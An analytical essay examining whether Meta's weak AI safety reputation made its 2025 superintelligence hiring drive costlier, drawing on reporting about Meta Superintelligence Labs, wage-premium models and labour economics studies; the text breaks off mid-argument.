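# Did Meta's safety record cost it researchers? The 2025 superintelligence hiring drive as a test of talent-market pressure

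## Meta's 2025 hiring drive and the question it raises

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the AI research and model-building division of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025, during a recruiting campaign that drew researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and other competitors. Some offers reportedly passed $100 million, among the largest ever reported for employees.

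Meta also had one of the weaker safety records among frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A safety record here means what a company has done, published and promised about the harms of its AI, including both present harms, such as those to children, and possible catastrophes. Many people who worry about those harms hope that researchers will avoid careless employers, who would then have to improve in order to hire. Meta's 2025 hiring drive is a fair test of that hope because a company with a poor record was trying to recruit the people whose choices were supposed to discipline it.

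### Why a few hundred researchers are worth so much

To build a frontier language model, researchers first run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model until it predicts text well. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and handle images or speech. A failed run wastes a great deal of expensive machine time. People learn this work mostly by doing it, and only a handful of companies do it at full scale. Industry insiders estimate that fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide are qualified to build the most advanced models, according to *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025). This is an informed guess, as nobody has made a proper count, but Zuckerberg also described a small pool. In an interview quoted by the technology writer Siegler, he spoke of a small number of top researchers whom all the labs want,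 and said it made sense to "do whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 a team needs.

A pay package is the total value of the salary, bonus and shares that an employer promises over several years, most of it usually in shares. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Meta offered packages of up to $300 million over four years. A recruit would receive the full amount only by staying until all the shares vest. These sums look less strange when compared with the cost of the computers used for AI.

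If Meta hired 50 people and paid each $100 million over four years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year on them. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Meta planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it for AI. The team's pay would equal less than 2% of that. Zuckerberg made this argument in July 2025, when he told The Information, a technology news outlet, that paying heavily for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. An employer that compares pay with capital spending in this way can afford offers large enough to overcome a good deal of reluctance.

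The researchers can be choosy about where they work. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Goldman that the big AI companies watch each other's pay closely and pay very similar amounts on average. Researchers also move easily between labs. Luke Metz, who joined MSL in August 2026, had worked at OpenAI, left for the startup Thinking Machines Lab and gone back to OpenAI. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, called him only the latest leading researcher to jump between several rival labs. Someone with an offer from Meta in 2025 could often have kept or taken a well-paid job elsewhere, so conditions for choosing an employer on principle were about as favourable as in any labour market.

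### From Llama 4 to the new division

Meta needed outsiders because its own models had fallen behind. Its Llama models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For a while, Llama set the standard for such models. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter assessment from the days after Llama 4 came out, describes the largest Llama 3.1 model of July 2024 as the first open-weight model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4.

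Llama 4 followed on 5 April 2025. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. The headline result was Maverick's high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. But an experimental version that Meta did not release had earned that score. LMArena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters, and they tightened their rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" (also reported by The Decoder).

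Interconnects called the Llama 4 models' test scores solid and the released Maverick "quite smart", but complained that both models needed too much memory for the hobbyists and academics who had built on earlier Llamas. Behemoth was a bigger problem. In May 2025 Nusca, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta had delayed it until the autumn or later because engineers could not improve it enough, and that senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

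None of this had to do with the harms of AI, which makes it harder to tell whether Meta's safety record put researchers off. A researcher who hesitated over Meta in June 2025 may have worried about the effects of its chatbots on teenagers, or may have doubted that the company could build a good model. The leaderboard affair bears on both concerns, since a company that is loose with its benchmark results gives people some reason to wonder about its safety tests as well.

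Zuckerberg's first large move was to recruit a leader. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a team working on "superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Scale was best known for labelling the data that major developers, including Google and OpenAI, use to train their models. Meta got 49% of the company but no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), which suggests that much of the price was for Wang. Wang was a founder and manager, not a computer scientist. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, flagged this as a risk with Meta's many AI scientists, some of whom had already left.

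Zuckerberg did much of the remaining recruiting in person. He kept his own list of targets, hosted candidates for lunch and dinner at his California homes, and discussed them with senior colleagues in a WhatsApp group named "Recruiting Party", according to Bloomberg and *New York Times* reporting summarised in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team*. Meta then planned a team of about 50.

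Zuckerberg made the effort official in the memo of 30 June, which Fortune (2025) published in full. He created MSL, made Wang Meta's chief AI officer, and put Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, in charge of AI products and applied research. He also named eleven new researchers and engineers. By their descriptions in the memo, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice startup Sesame. The list was incomplete. In *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, Palazzolo and Huang counted 14 researchers hired by then, besides two executives.

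Zuckerberg said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but the word generally means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In the memo, he bases the case for Meta on its computing power, its experience with products that reach billions of people, its lead in AI glasses and a company structure that permits "vastly greater conviction and boldness". The word "safety" does not appear. Staff announcements don't usually set out safety policy, so the omission is weak evidence, but the advantages he lists are a fair guide to what he thought would attract people.

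### The parts of the division

MSL began as a roof over teams that mostly existed already: the group that built the Llama models, the AI product teams, and FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-standing research laboratory. The new element was a small lab for the next generation of models. In August 2025 Wang rearranged all this into four groups, which Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, describes from a leaked memo:

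- TBD Lab, under Wang, trains Meta's largest models.
- FAIR, under Rob Fergus and LeCun, does longer-term research and passes its ideas to TBD Lab's training runs.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, puts the models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel, runs the chips and data centres.

"TBD" stands for "to be determined", according to the business news site Capital Brief, and the placeholder became the name. Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits on the June list, became chief scientist. Wang dissolved the team that had been developing Llama and, according to the memo, moved its members to the three groups other than TBD Lab.

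Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers at MSL, most of whom already worked for Meta and never had to decide whether to join. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) describes the expensive recruits as a "small, high-priced cadre" at the top. Many of them went to TBD Lab, which according to The Decoder worked almost entirely apart from the rest of Meta. The question of whether Meta lost researchers because of its reputation is therefore mostly about a few dozen people.

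By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count that Glover cites. It then froze hiring in the division, except where Wang personally approved it. A Meta spokesperson called this basic organisational planning. Whatever the reason for the freeze, a drop in arrivals after August 2025 is not by itself evidence that researchers had turned against the company.

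### Talent-market pressure and its four links

Talent-market pressure is the pressure a company faces to behave better when skilled people refuse to join, demand more pay to join, or leave. A safety record can produce this pressure only if four conditions hold, each depending on the one before.

1. Researchers know the record. They have heard what the company did and promised, or can find out without much trouble.
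2. They mind it. This is a matter of comparison, because someone who thinks all frontier developers equally reckless has no reason on that score to prefer one to another. Some who mind may even join in the hope of improving things from inside.
3. Their minding costs the company something. Posts stay empty, weaker candidates fill them, pay goes up, or people whom the company wanted to keep walk out.
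4. The cost changes the company's conduct. Managers have to notice it, trace it to the safety record and not to (say) constant reorganisation, and conclude that mending the record is cheaper than paying up.

Meta could fully staff its lab even if researchers widely disapproved of its safety record. Scarcity gives researchers great power in one way, but a team of 50 is only a twentieth of a pool of 1,000. If four in five of those people refused to work for Meta at any price, 200 would remain, four times as many as the team needed. The true margin was thinner, because not all of the 200 would have the right specialism or want to move.

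Meta (2025) told investors with its second-quarter results that employee pay would be the second-largest driver of its expense growth in 2026, after infrastructure, as it added technical talent. The accounts do not show how much of that extra pay, if any, goes to overcoming doubts about safety.

There are three possible answers. Meta's reputation may not have deterred researchers, because they did not know about its safety record or did not mind it. It may have deterred them until Meta offered enough money to overcome their doubts. Or it may have had a partial effect, keeping some people away, leading others to leave, or pushing Meta to change some of its practices.

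A list of who joined cannot show whether Meta's safety record cost it researchers. A researcher who accepted may never have looked into the record, may have looked and not cared, or may have been troubled by it but taken the money. Refusals are nearly as hard to interpret. When several people turned down enormous offers in the summer of 2025, Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* acknowledged that there were doubtless many reasons for not wanting to join. The doubts about Meta that Goldman heard in June concerned professional prestige and the layoff of some 3,600 people earlier in the year, not safety.

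Better evidence would look different for each answer. If reputation deterred no one, Meta should have paid roughly what a rival with a cleaner record and the same urgent need would have paid, and people who declined should have had other reasons. If Meta outbid real doubts, it should have paid more than such a rival, and some recruits should have voiced those doubts. High pay alone proves little, though, because a disappointing flagship model and repeated reorganisations would also have raised it. If talent-market pressure partly succeeded, there should be people who declined or left over safety and said so, and a later change in Meta's conduct that plausibly resulted from losing them.

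## How a bad safety reputation could make hiring harder

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that researchers can improve AI companies by choosing where to work. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with Meta, OpenAI and Google for researchers. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a developer adopts a safety practice that researchers admire, some of them join the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to stop losing staff.

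If he is right, Meta's weak safety record should have made hiring harder in 2025, and that should have given Meta a reason to improve its record.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main example in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic put one of its first teams on it, and the work had no commercial use for three or four years, but it attracted recruits. Amodei says he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. He thinks some companies found the work inspiring and others feared looking irresponsible. Anthropic then lost its advantage and had to find a new one. He welcomes this because the aim is to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

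The argument requires a leader that rivals fear losing researchers to. Amodei accepts this, and it puts Anthropic in an awkward position. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he described a struggle to balance the company's mission against commercial survival, even though investors had just valued it at $380 billion. A lab in this position has to give up enough speed for safety to set an example worth copying, but not so much that it stops attracting ambitious researchers.

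There is some evidence that safety work attracts staff, but it is narrow. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling powerful future AI, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, read the move as a sign that safety commitments might come to matter more in hiring, and added that engineers might avoid reckless companies for fear of sharing the blame. But Leike's job was safety, which is close to impossible to work on at a company that denies its safety team resources. Someone who tunes training runs can still do that well at a careless company, and Meta's new lab mostly needed such people because it existed to train large models.

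Those people have many reasons to prefer one lab to another. Fortune (2025), drawing partly on a report by the investment firm SignalFire, reported in June that people were drawn to Anthropic by its commitment to safety, but also by autonomy for researchers, flexible work, clear career paths and a model that developers liked. Nobody has shown how much each of these mattered.

It is harder still to show that rivals copied Anthropic in order to hire. Amodei's key example is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do if it finds them. In a July 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that Anthropic published the first one and that people inside other companies then used it to argue for their own. In that account, the rivals' existing employees did the persuading, and hiring played no part. Dubach objects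 in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the companies may all have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. Amodei made a more modest claim to Michael Froman in another interview on The Singju Post, saying that Anthropic had often but not always caused other companies to follow.

A company might also copy only the appearance of safety. Amodei says he left OpenAI partly because it recruited people with a story about its good purposes that he came to think was insincere. But he also told Fridman that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. Both may be true, but he spent about five years at OpenAI before acting on his doubts. If someone that senior needed years to judge whether the company was sincere, an outsider with a week to answer a job offer could easily get it wrong.

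### The price of a bad name

Adam Smith noticed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that pay depends partly on how honourable a job is. The public executioner, he wrote, earned more for the work involved than any common tradesman. Economists now call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. Employers must offer it when a job has a feature that workers dislike, such as danger, night shifts or a bad reputation.

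A simple model shows how this applies to a researcher with an offer from Meta. Let P be the yearly pay Meta offers, A the value in money of everything else that attracts the researcher to Meta, and D the amount, again in money, by which they dislike its safety record. Let p, a and d stand for the same three things at their present employer. The researcher moves if

P + A − D > p + a − d

Here p includes any unvested shares. The other attractions can be large. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Rearranging the formula gives the pay that Meta has to beat:

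p + (a − A) + (D − d)

The last bracket, D − d, is the reputation premium, the part of the extra pay that Meta owes to its bad name alone.

Suppose a researcher earns $3 million a year at another lab. To move to Meta, they would want an extra $1 million a year even if the two labs had equal safety records, and another $2 million because they prefer their present lab's record. Meta would have to offer more than $6 million, and $2 million of the increase would be the reputation premium.

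The premium should be largest for researchers at the labs with the best safety reputations, because only the difference between the two employers matters. D is zero for a researcher who has never heard about Meta's record.

It's unclear whether wealth makes researchers more willing to turn down an offer on principle. Someone who already has $20 million can more easily afford to refuse another $20 million. But Tara Shulman, a financial adviser, told Axios that clients with a lot of stock still worry that their luck will change. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining power. People who think they have only a few years of very high pay left may be less willing to give up one of those years.

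### A hundred candidates

The effect on a company depends on how these premiums vary across the people it could hire. In an invented example, a company has 100 equally good candidates. Despite its safety record, 30 would join without a premium, 40 would need an extra $2 million a year, 20 would need an extra $20 million a year, and 10 would refuse at any price. The company first hires the people who need the smallest premiums. It can either pay everyone the same premium, which must be high enough for the most reluctant person it hires, or negotiate with each person separately.

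| People hired | Yearly cost with one premium for all | Yearly cost with separate bargains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | $100 million | $40 million |
| 90 | $1.8 billion | $480 million |
| 95 | Impossible | Impossible |

Suppose 70 of 100 candidates mind a company's bad safety reputation and the other 30 are indifferent. The company can hire 20 people without paying extra. To hire 50, it needs all 30 indifferent candidates and 20 of those who want an extra $2 million. If it negotiates with each candidate separately, it pays the premium only to those 20, for a total of $40 million. If it has to pay everyone the same premium, the total rises to $100 million because the 30 indifferent candidates receive it too. The company can't hire 95 people because only 90 of the candidates are willing to join.

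The effect on hiring costs depends on the marginal candidate, the last person the employer must persuade to fill its posts. If the 10 refusers became 30, because everyone in the $20 million group joined them, hiring 50 people would cost the same as before. A small change among people who hardly mind can raise costs more. If 20 of the 30 indifferent candidates came to want a $2 million premium, a company hiring just 20 people would go from paying no premium to paying $20 million a year if it bargained with each person separately, or $40 million if it paid everyone the same premium. So campaigners may put more pressure on a company by making many researchers slightly uneasy than by making a few committed opponents angrier.

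The cost can also jump if a company must pay everyone the same premium. Hiring 70 people at $2 million each costs $140 million a year, but if the 71st wants $20 million, everyone must get that much and the bill rises to $1.42 billion. If the company negotiates with each person separately, the 71st adds only $20 million. A company with a bad reputation therefore has a strong reason to negotiate separately, as Zuckerberg did in 2025.

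Negotiating pay separately with each recruit also has drawbacks. The employer has to guess the lowest pay each candidate would accept, candidates have an incentive to overstate it, and colleagues find out what others earn. Amodei gave fairness as his reason for not matching Meta's offers. In the July 2025 interview on The Singju Post, he said that Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it. He said that someone whose name Zuckerberg hits with a dart should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague. He thought that making exceptions in a panic would damage Anthropic's culture more than losing a few people. An employer with that policy is close to the one-premium case, so a bad reputation would cost it far more than it would cost Meta.

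This argument depends heavily on the assumption that all the candidates are equally good. If only three people in the world know how to fix a certain training problem and two of them refuse, the third is the marginal candidate, however many others are willing to come. Candidates may also differ in motivation. Amodei said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", by which he meant commitment to a mission, and he doubted that it was getting the most enthusiastic people. He runs a competitor, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, a company can fill every post and still do worse work because of its reputation.

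### Three hypotheses and what they predict

The three possible effects of Meta's reputation on hiring are no deterrence, deterrence outbid (money overcame the doubts) and partial deterrence. Each would produce a different pattern of offers, refusals and departures.

| Hypothesis | Offers | Refusals | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | Meta pays what an equally desperate rival with a clean record would pay | People cite their shares, their colleagues or doubts about Meta's models | People leave for better work or pay, whatever the new employer's safety record |
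| Deterrence outbid | Meta pays more than such a rival, especially to people from labs with better records | People hesitate over safety, then accept a higher offer | Few leave over safety until their shares have vested |
| Partial deterrence | Meta pays more and still leaves posts empty or settles for second choices | Some people refuse over safety at any price | Some leave over safety early and give up their unvested shares |

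Different hypotheses can be true of different people. Suppose a company hires 50 people. Its safety record did not deter 30 of them, and higher pay overcame the concerns of the other 20. Another 10 people would not join at any salary, but the company may never notice because it filled its posts without them.

Departures are the hardest evidence to interpret. The people who joined Meta in 2025 had just shown that its safety record did not deter them at the pay offered, so very few are likely to leave over safety unless they learn something new. A lack of such departures would therefore fit all three hypotheses. If a researcher did quit over safety within a year and gave up tens of millions of dollars in shares, that would be much better evidence, because the sacrifice would make the stated reason more believable.

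The reasons researchers give for accepting or refusing an offer may not be the real ones. Someone who turns down a fortune because their OpenAI shares are worth more may prefer to cite principle, because it sounds better. People who accept have good reason to keep quiet about any doubts. Even the reasons for a famous departure can be disputed. Lazzaro writes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, but Amodei told Fridman that it was false to say they left because they disliked commercialisation, and that the disagreement was over how to do it.

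### Why high pay alone cannot decide

Pay is the most visible evidence about Meta's hiring and the easiest to misread, because P is the only term in the formula that outsiders can see. Suppose Meta offers $25 million a year to a researcher who earns $15 million. The extra $10 million could be $6 million to make up for Meta's weaker models, $2 million for its internal disorder and $2 million for a rival's counter-offer, with nothing for safety. The same offer could also consist of $4 million for those three things and a reputation premium of $6 million.

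Besides the disappointment of Llama 4, Meta faced reports of conflict among its leaders. The Decoder (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed about how fast to pursue superintelligence, a claim Meta dismissed as manufactured. A candidate who only half-believed such reports might still have asked for more money, or for more of it up front.

Shares make it harder to tell how much of a pay offer makes up for Meta's reputation. Axios reports that some researchers want stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, because they expect it to rise. Someone who leaves OpenAI with $40 million in unvested shares, due over four years, gives up $10 million a year, or $20 million a year if they expect the shares to double. Meta would have to match that before any extra pay could count as compensation for its reputation.

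Anthropic's pay is a reason not to treat high salaries as a sign of a bad reputation. By August 2026 it paid the biggest salaries in AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, even though it had built its reputation on safety. Amodei had reportedly begun to worry that new people were coming for the money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a culture interview for all Anthropic candidates that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, though applicants who want the money can presumably guess the right answer. A good safety reputation should let a company pay less, other things being equal, but other differences in this market were large enough to hide any such discount.

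No company in 2025 combined Meta's technical problems, hurry and cash with a good safety record, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The next best guide is how much pay people in other lines of work give up on ethical grounds, which gives a rough sense of how much extra a company with a bad reputation might have to offer.

### Private reluctance and organised refusal

So far each candidate has decided alone. When a company's reputation is diffuse, people form a view from what they hear and privately accept or decline. The company may get a polite no without a reason. It can raise its offer or approach someone else, but nobody has told it what change in its conduct would have persuaded the candidate to accept.

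Organised refusal is different because a group makes a public demand and asks people not to work at the company until it is met. This makes the problem clearer to managers. It can also increase the social pressure not to join, since a recruit would be going against colleagues.

Suppose that 25 of the 30 indifferent candidates in the example sign a pledge not to join until the company publishes stricter testing rules. To hire 50 people, the company must now take the 5 who still need no premium, all 40 who want $2 million and 5 who want $20 million. The yearly cost rises from $40 million to $180 million if the company negotiates each premium separately, and from $100 million to $1 billion if it pays everyone the same premium. The pledge has such a large effect because it removes candidates who would have joined without a premium.

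They are also the hardest people to recruit to a pledge, because they don't much mind the company's record. Each person who holds out gives up a large sum, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer company. The pledge also gets harder to keep as more people refuse, because the company will offer the next person more to break it. Sellers who agree to keep a price up have the same temptation to cheat, usually without a buyer who can offer one of them $100 million.

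There seems to have been no prominent campaign in 2025 to persuade researchers to turn Meta down, though a small or private effort could easily have gone unnoticed. AI researchers can organise across companies. In July 2026, a group from the AI labs wrote a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to refuse a job. Any pressure Meta faced from candidates in 2025 was probably diffuse, the kind a rich employer can most easily overcome by offering individual candidates more money.

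### Whether the careful should stay away

Some people who share the worry about careless companies think refusing to join them is a mistake. The argument goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving a declining organisation (exit) from staying and complaining (voice). Hirschman saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. For example, when the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the state school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements.

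The same thing could happen at an AI lab. In the invented example, a company that hires 50 people takes everyone who doesn't mind its record, some who mind a little, and none who mind a lot. If it picked 50 at random from the 90 who would join for enough money, about 11 would be people who wanted $20 million to overcome their objections. They would be the most likely to ask for another round of tests or object to a rushed release. Careful researchers who refuse to join may leave those decisions to people who care less about safety.

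Amodei's account of how safety frameworks spread gives this objection some support. He says Anthropic's policy gave people at other companies "permission" to press their leaders to adopt one. If every researcher who cared about safety had already moved to Anthropic, nobody would have been left at those companies to do so.

Amodei, however, thinks arguing from inside is mostly a waste of effort. He told Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and that a person who disagrees should leave with people they trust and show that another way works. He had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and for a time his work used half the company's computing power. Even so, he said in the Singju Post interview, training the models did not give him control over when the company released them, how it governed itself or what it told the public. A new recruit to Meta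 would have had less authority than he did, and would have risked losing a fortune in unvested shares by making trouble.

Hirschman thought exit could sometimes strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Top AI researchers can leave whenever they like, and some make their departure part of the complaint. In February, Axios (2026) reported that insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the dangers of the technology, some by quitting in protest. Leike had done the same in 2024. A company can try to prevent this, but OpenAI drew heavy criticism that year for making employees sign non-disparagement agreements. People who decline an offer have much less to tell the public, because they never worked at the company.

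Hirschman's worry doesn't account for where researchers work after they refuse an offer. If they work at a more careful lab, that lab gets stronger and its rivals have more reason to copy it. This helps only if the lab really is more careful. Dubach notes that Anthropic, five years after its founding, had become one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up its models.

The choice between refusing and joining depends a good deal on how easily the company can find someone else. If it wants 20 people and one of the 30 indifferent candidates starts to care about safety and declines, it hires another at no extra cost, and the lab loses a possible dissenter. If it wants 70, the same refusal forces it to hire someone who costs at least $20 million a year more. TBD Lab has only a few dozen posts, which are easy to fill, so one refusal costs Meta little. But each member of so small a group has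 a better chance of being heard than an engineer among thousands. A researcher weighing an offer in 2025 could only guess how many others would accept.

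## How much pay workers elsewhere give up on ethical grounds

Economists have tried to measure how much extra pay people want to work for an employer they think does harm, and how much pay they will give up to work for one they admire. They have studied Swiss employees, Brazilian job seekers and online workers doing one-minute tasks for a few cents. They haven't studied people with offers from Meta, but their results give a rough idea of how much extra Meta would have had to pay researchers if they minded its safety record.

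### Extra pay for disreputable work

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral different industries were, then compared the ratings with the hourly wages of tens of thousands of Swiss employees from 2010 to 2016. Wages were 7.4% to 14.8% higher in industries rated one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more immoral, depending on which industries the economists included and whom they asked. They allowed for age, experience, managerial duties and the size of the industry. But weapons makers and lenders may pay well for reasons unrelated to their reputation, such as high profits, so the Swiss figures can't show that a bad reputation causes higher pay.

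The economists therefore set up small labour markets in a laboratory, where only the morality of the work differed. In groups of six, 240 participants bid over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client, a real person who would later pick one of ten options without knowing what each one did. Nine of the options paid the client one Swiss franc and increased a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. The tenth paid the client nothing and reduced the donation. Some groups bid for the job of recommending a good option. The others bid for the job of recommending the bad one and assuring the client in writing that it was the best option for both the client and the children.

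Pay for honest advice settled at around 2.90 francs. Dishonest advice paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the rounds, even though the people who stayed out of it could see what the others were earning.

Beforehand, everyone had played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, and Schneider and colleagues classed some participants as honest based on how they played. About a fifth of this honest group never bid for the dishonest job, though they could have asked for as much as 50 francs, some 17 times the pay for honest advice. Only 4% of the other participants never bid. In a typical round, about three-quarters of the less honest participants got dishonest work, compared with half of the honest ones.

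A further experiment, with 354 participants, tested whether people avoid harmful work to prevent the harm or to avoid taking part in it. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths in the United States and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computer players took any job that the humans left, so refusing it prevented nothing. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the sum moved, so a person who cared only about the result should have wanted it. The honest participants still bid for it less often than the others (79% against 97%) and asked for more money. One person left the session and gave up the earnings from it, knowing that this would not change the donations.

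If AI researchers resemble these students, some would avoid Meta even if they believed they could do good there. Their absence could make a difference inside the company. Across the harmful job and a matching beneficial one, honest workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and the others 16%. But, to the economists' surprise, people paid for it more often in the harmful job, perhaps because its higher wages made the better outcome easier to afford.

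Meta's own history includes a precedent from outside the laboratory. Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook, as the company was called until 2021, struggled to hire after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Former Facebook recruiters told CNBC in 2019 that the share of top-university graduates accepting its offers had dropped from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Facebook said the figures were wrong. If they were roughly right, a scandal can lead many recruits to turn this company down. But those graduates were choosing between employers with similar pay, and Facebook wasn't offering them several times what Google would.

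### Lower pay for an admired employer

Other researchers have studied the opposite case, an employer that tells applicants about its good works. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. She told a randomly chosen majority of 434 workers about the company's gifts to charity, then asked all 434 for the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute job. Those who read about the gifts asked for about 12% less, or 14 cents instead of 16, but the difference had only borderline statistical significance.

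The effect was much clearer among the best workers. People with perfect ratings from past employers normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, but the message cut that difference by about 6 cents. If the same pattern held among AI researchers, Meta's reputation would have mattered most to top performers, the only people it wanted to hire.

Burbano also worked with a real start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read a message about the start-up's wish to do good bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the rest. But the sample was only 79 people, and a few very high bids widened the gap, which shrinks from $58 to about $30 when the most extreme bids are left out.

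These discounts may not measure how much pay workers would give up on ethical grounds. On Mechanical Turk, the workers who asked for less tended to be those who took the charitable gifts as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. That matters when an unknown employer might refuse to pay. A researcher with an enforceable contract doesn't need Meta's safety record to judge whether the company will pay the salary, though the record might help predict whether it will keep less formal promises, such as access to computing power.

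For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry firm. They advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities and offered the 1,103 people who enquired either $11 or $15 an hour. Some of the offer letters, chosen at random, had four extra sentences saying that the firm served charitable clients at cost. At $11, 30% of people applied without those sentences and 38% with them. At $15, 41% applied without them and 49% with them.

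The four sentences therefore raised applications about three-quarters as much as an extra $4 an hour did. They added about 8 percentage points at either wage, so better pay did not make applicants care less about the firm's character, at least between $11 and $15. They also attracted different workers. Of the 170 people the firm hired, those who had read about the charities completed their tasks about 15% faster. High pay and good works together improved speed and accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. That gives some support to Amodei's view that Meta could not buy everything it wanted. It also fits Anthropic's decision to pay very well despite its reputation.

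In *Polarizing Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues asked 1,206 users of Brazil's largest job site to rate 20 job adverts each. The users knew the adverts were invented, but the site promised to use their ratings to find them suitable real vacancies, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. Some adverts mentioned the employer's environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices. On average, job seekers valued a mention of ESG at about 10% of pay and found it around 60% as appealing as working from home.

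Skilled workers valued ESG far more than unskilled workers did, about as much as a 16% raise compared with a 1% raise. *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, a 2025 follow-up by the same team, reported that ESG divided job seekers more than any other job feature apart from pay, and that it appealed most to highly educated, white and politically liberal people. AI researchers are highly educated, so they may care more about ESG than the average Brazilian job seeker does.

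For Meta's safety record to cost it researchers, they would also have to care about safety practices in particular. In Brazil, Colonnelli and colleagues found the strongest effects for environmental practices and a well-known certificate for ethical companies. They found no clear effect for governance practices such as rules against bribery and protection for whistleblowers. A company's procedures for testing its AI models seem closer to governance practices than to environmental ones.

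### Scientists comparing their own offers

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) studied biologists, the workers most like Meta's recruits. They were finishing research fellowships at leading universities and medical centres and looking for permanent jobs, mostly outside their old laboratories. Many of the jobs were at companies that wanted the same specialised training. Some employers would let them publish their findings and choose their own projects, and others would not.

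Some of the biologists had several offers at once, so Stern could compare what different employers had offered the same person. Firms that allowed publication offered about 25% less. A simple comparison of salaries at different firms would understate or hide this discount, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish.

The same problem affects estimates of Meta's reputation premium that compare its average pay with Anthropic's, because the two companies may employ people of different ability or in different specialisms. It would be much better to compare offers that Meta and a rival with a cleaner record made to the same researchers, though the comparison would still have to account for other differences between the labs.

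Stern's biologists gave up salary for the chance to publish, not on ethical grounds. Publishing helps a scientist's career and brings recognition from colleagues, so the lost salary is partly an investment. His result still shows that highly trained people will accept a substantial pay cut for something their profession values. This might even have helped Meta in 2025, because FAIR had a long tradition of publishing its research and the Llama models were open-weight.

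### From cents to tens of millions

Suppose, generously, that each of these effects would be the same share of pay for an AI researcher who earns $10 million a year.

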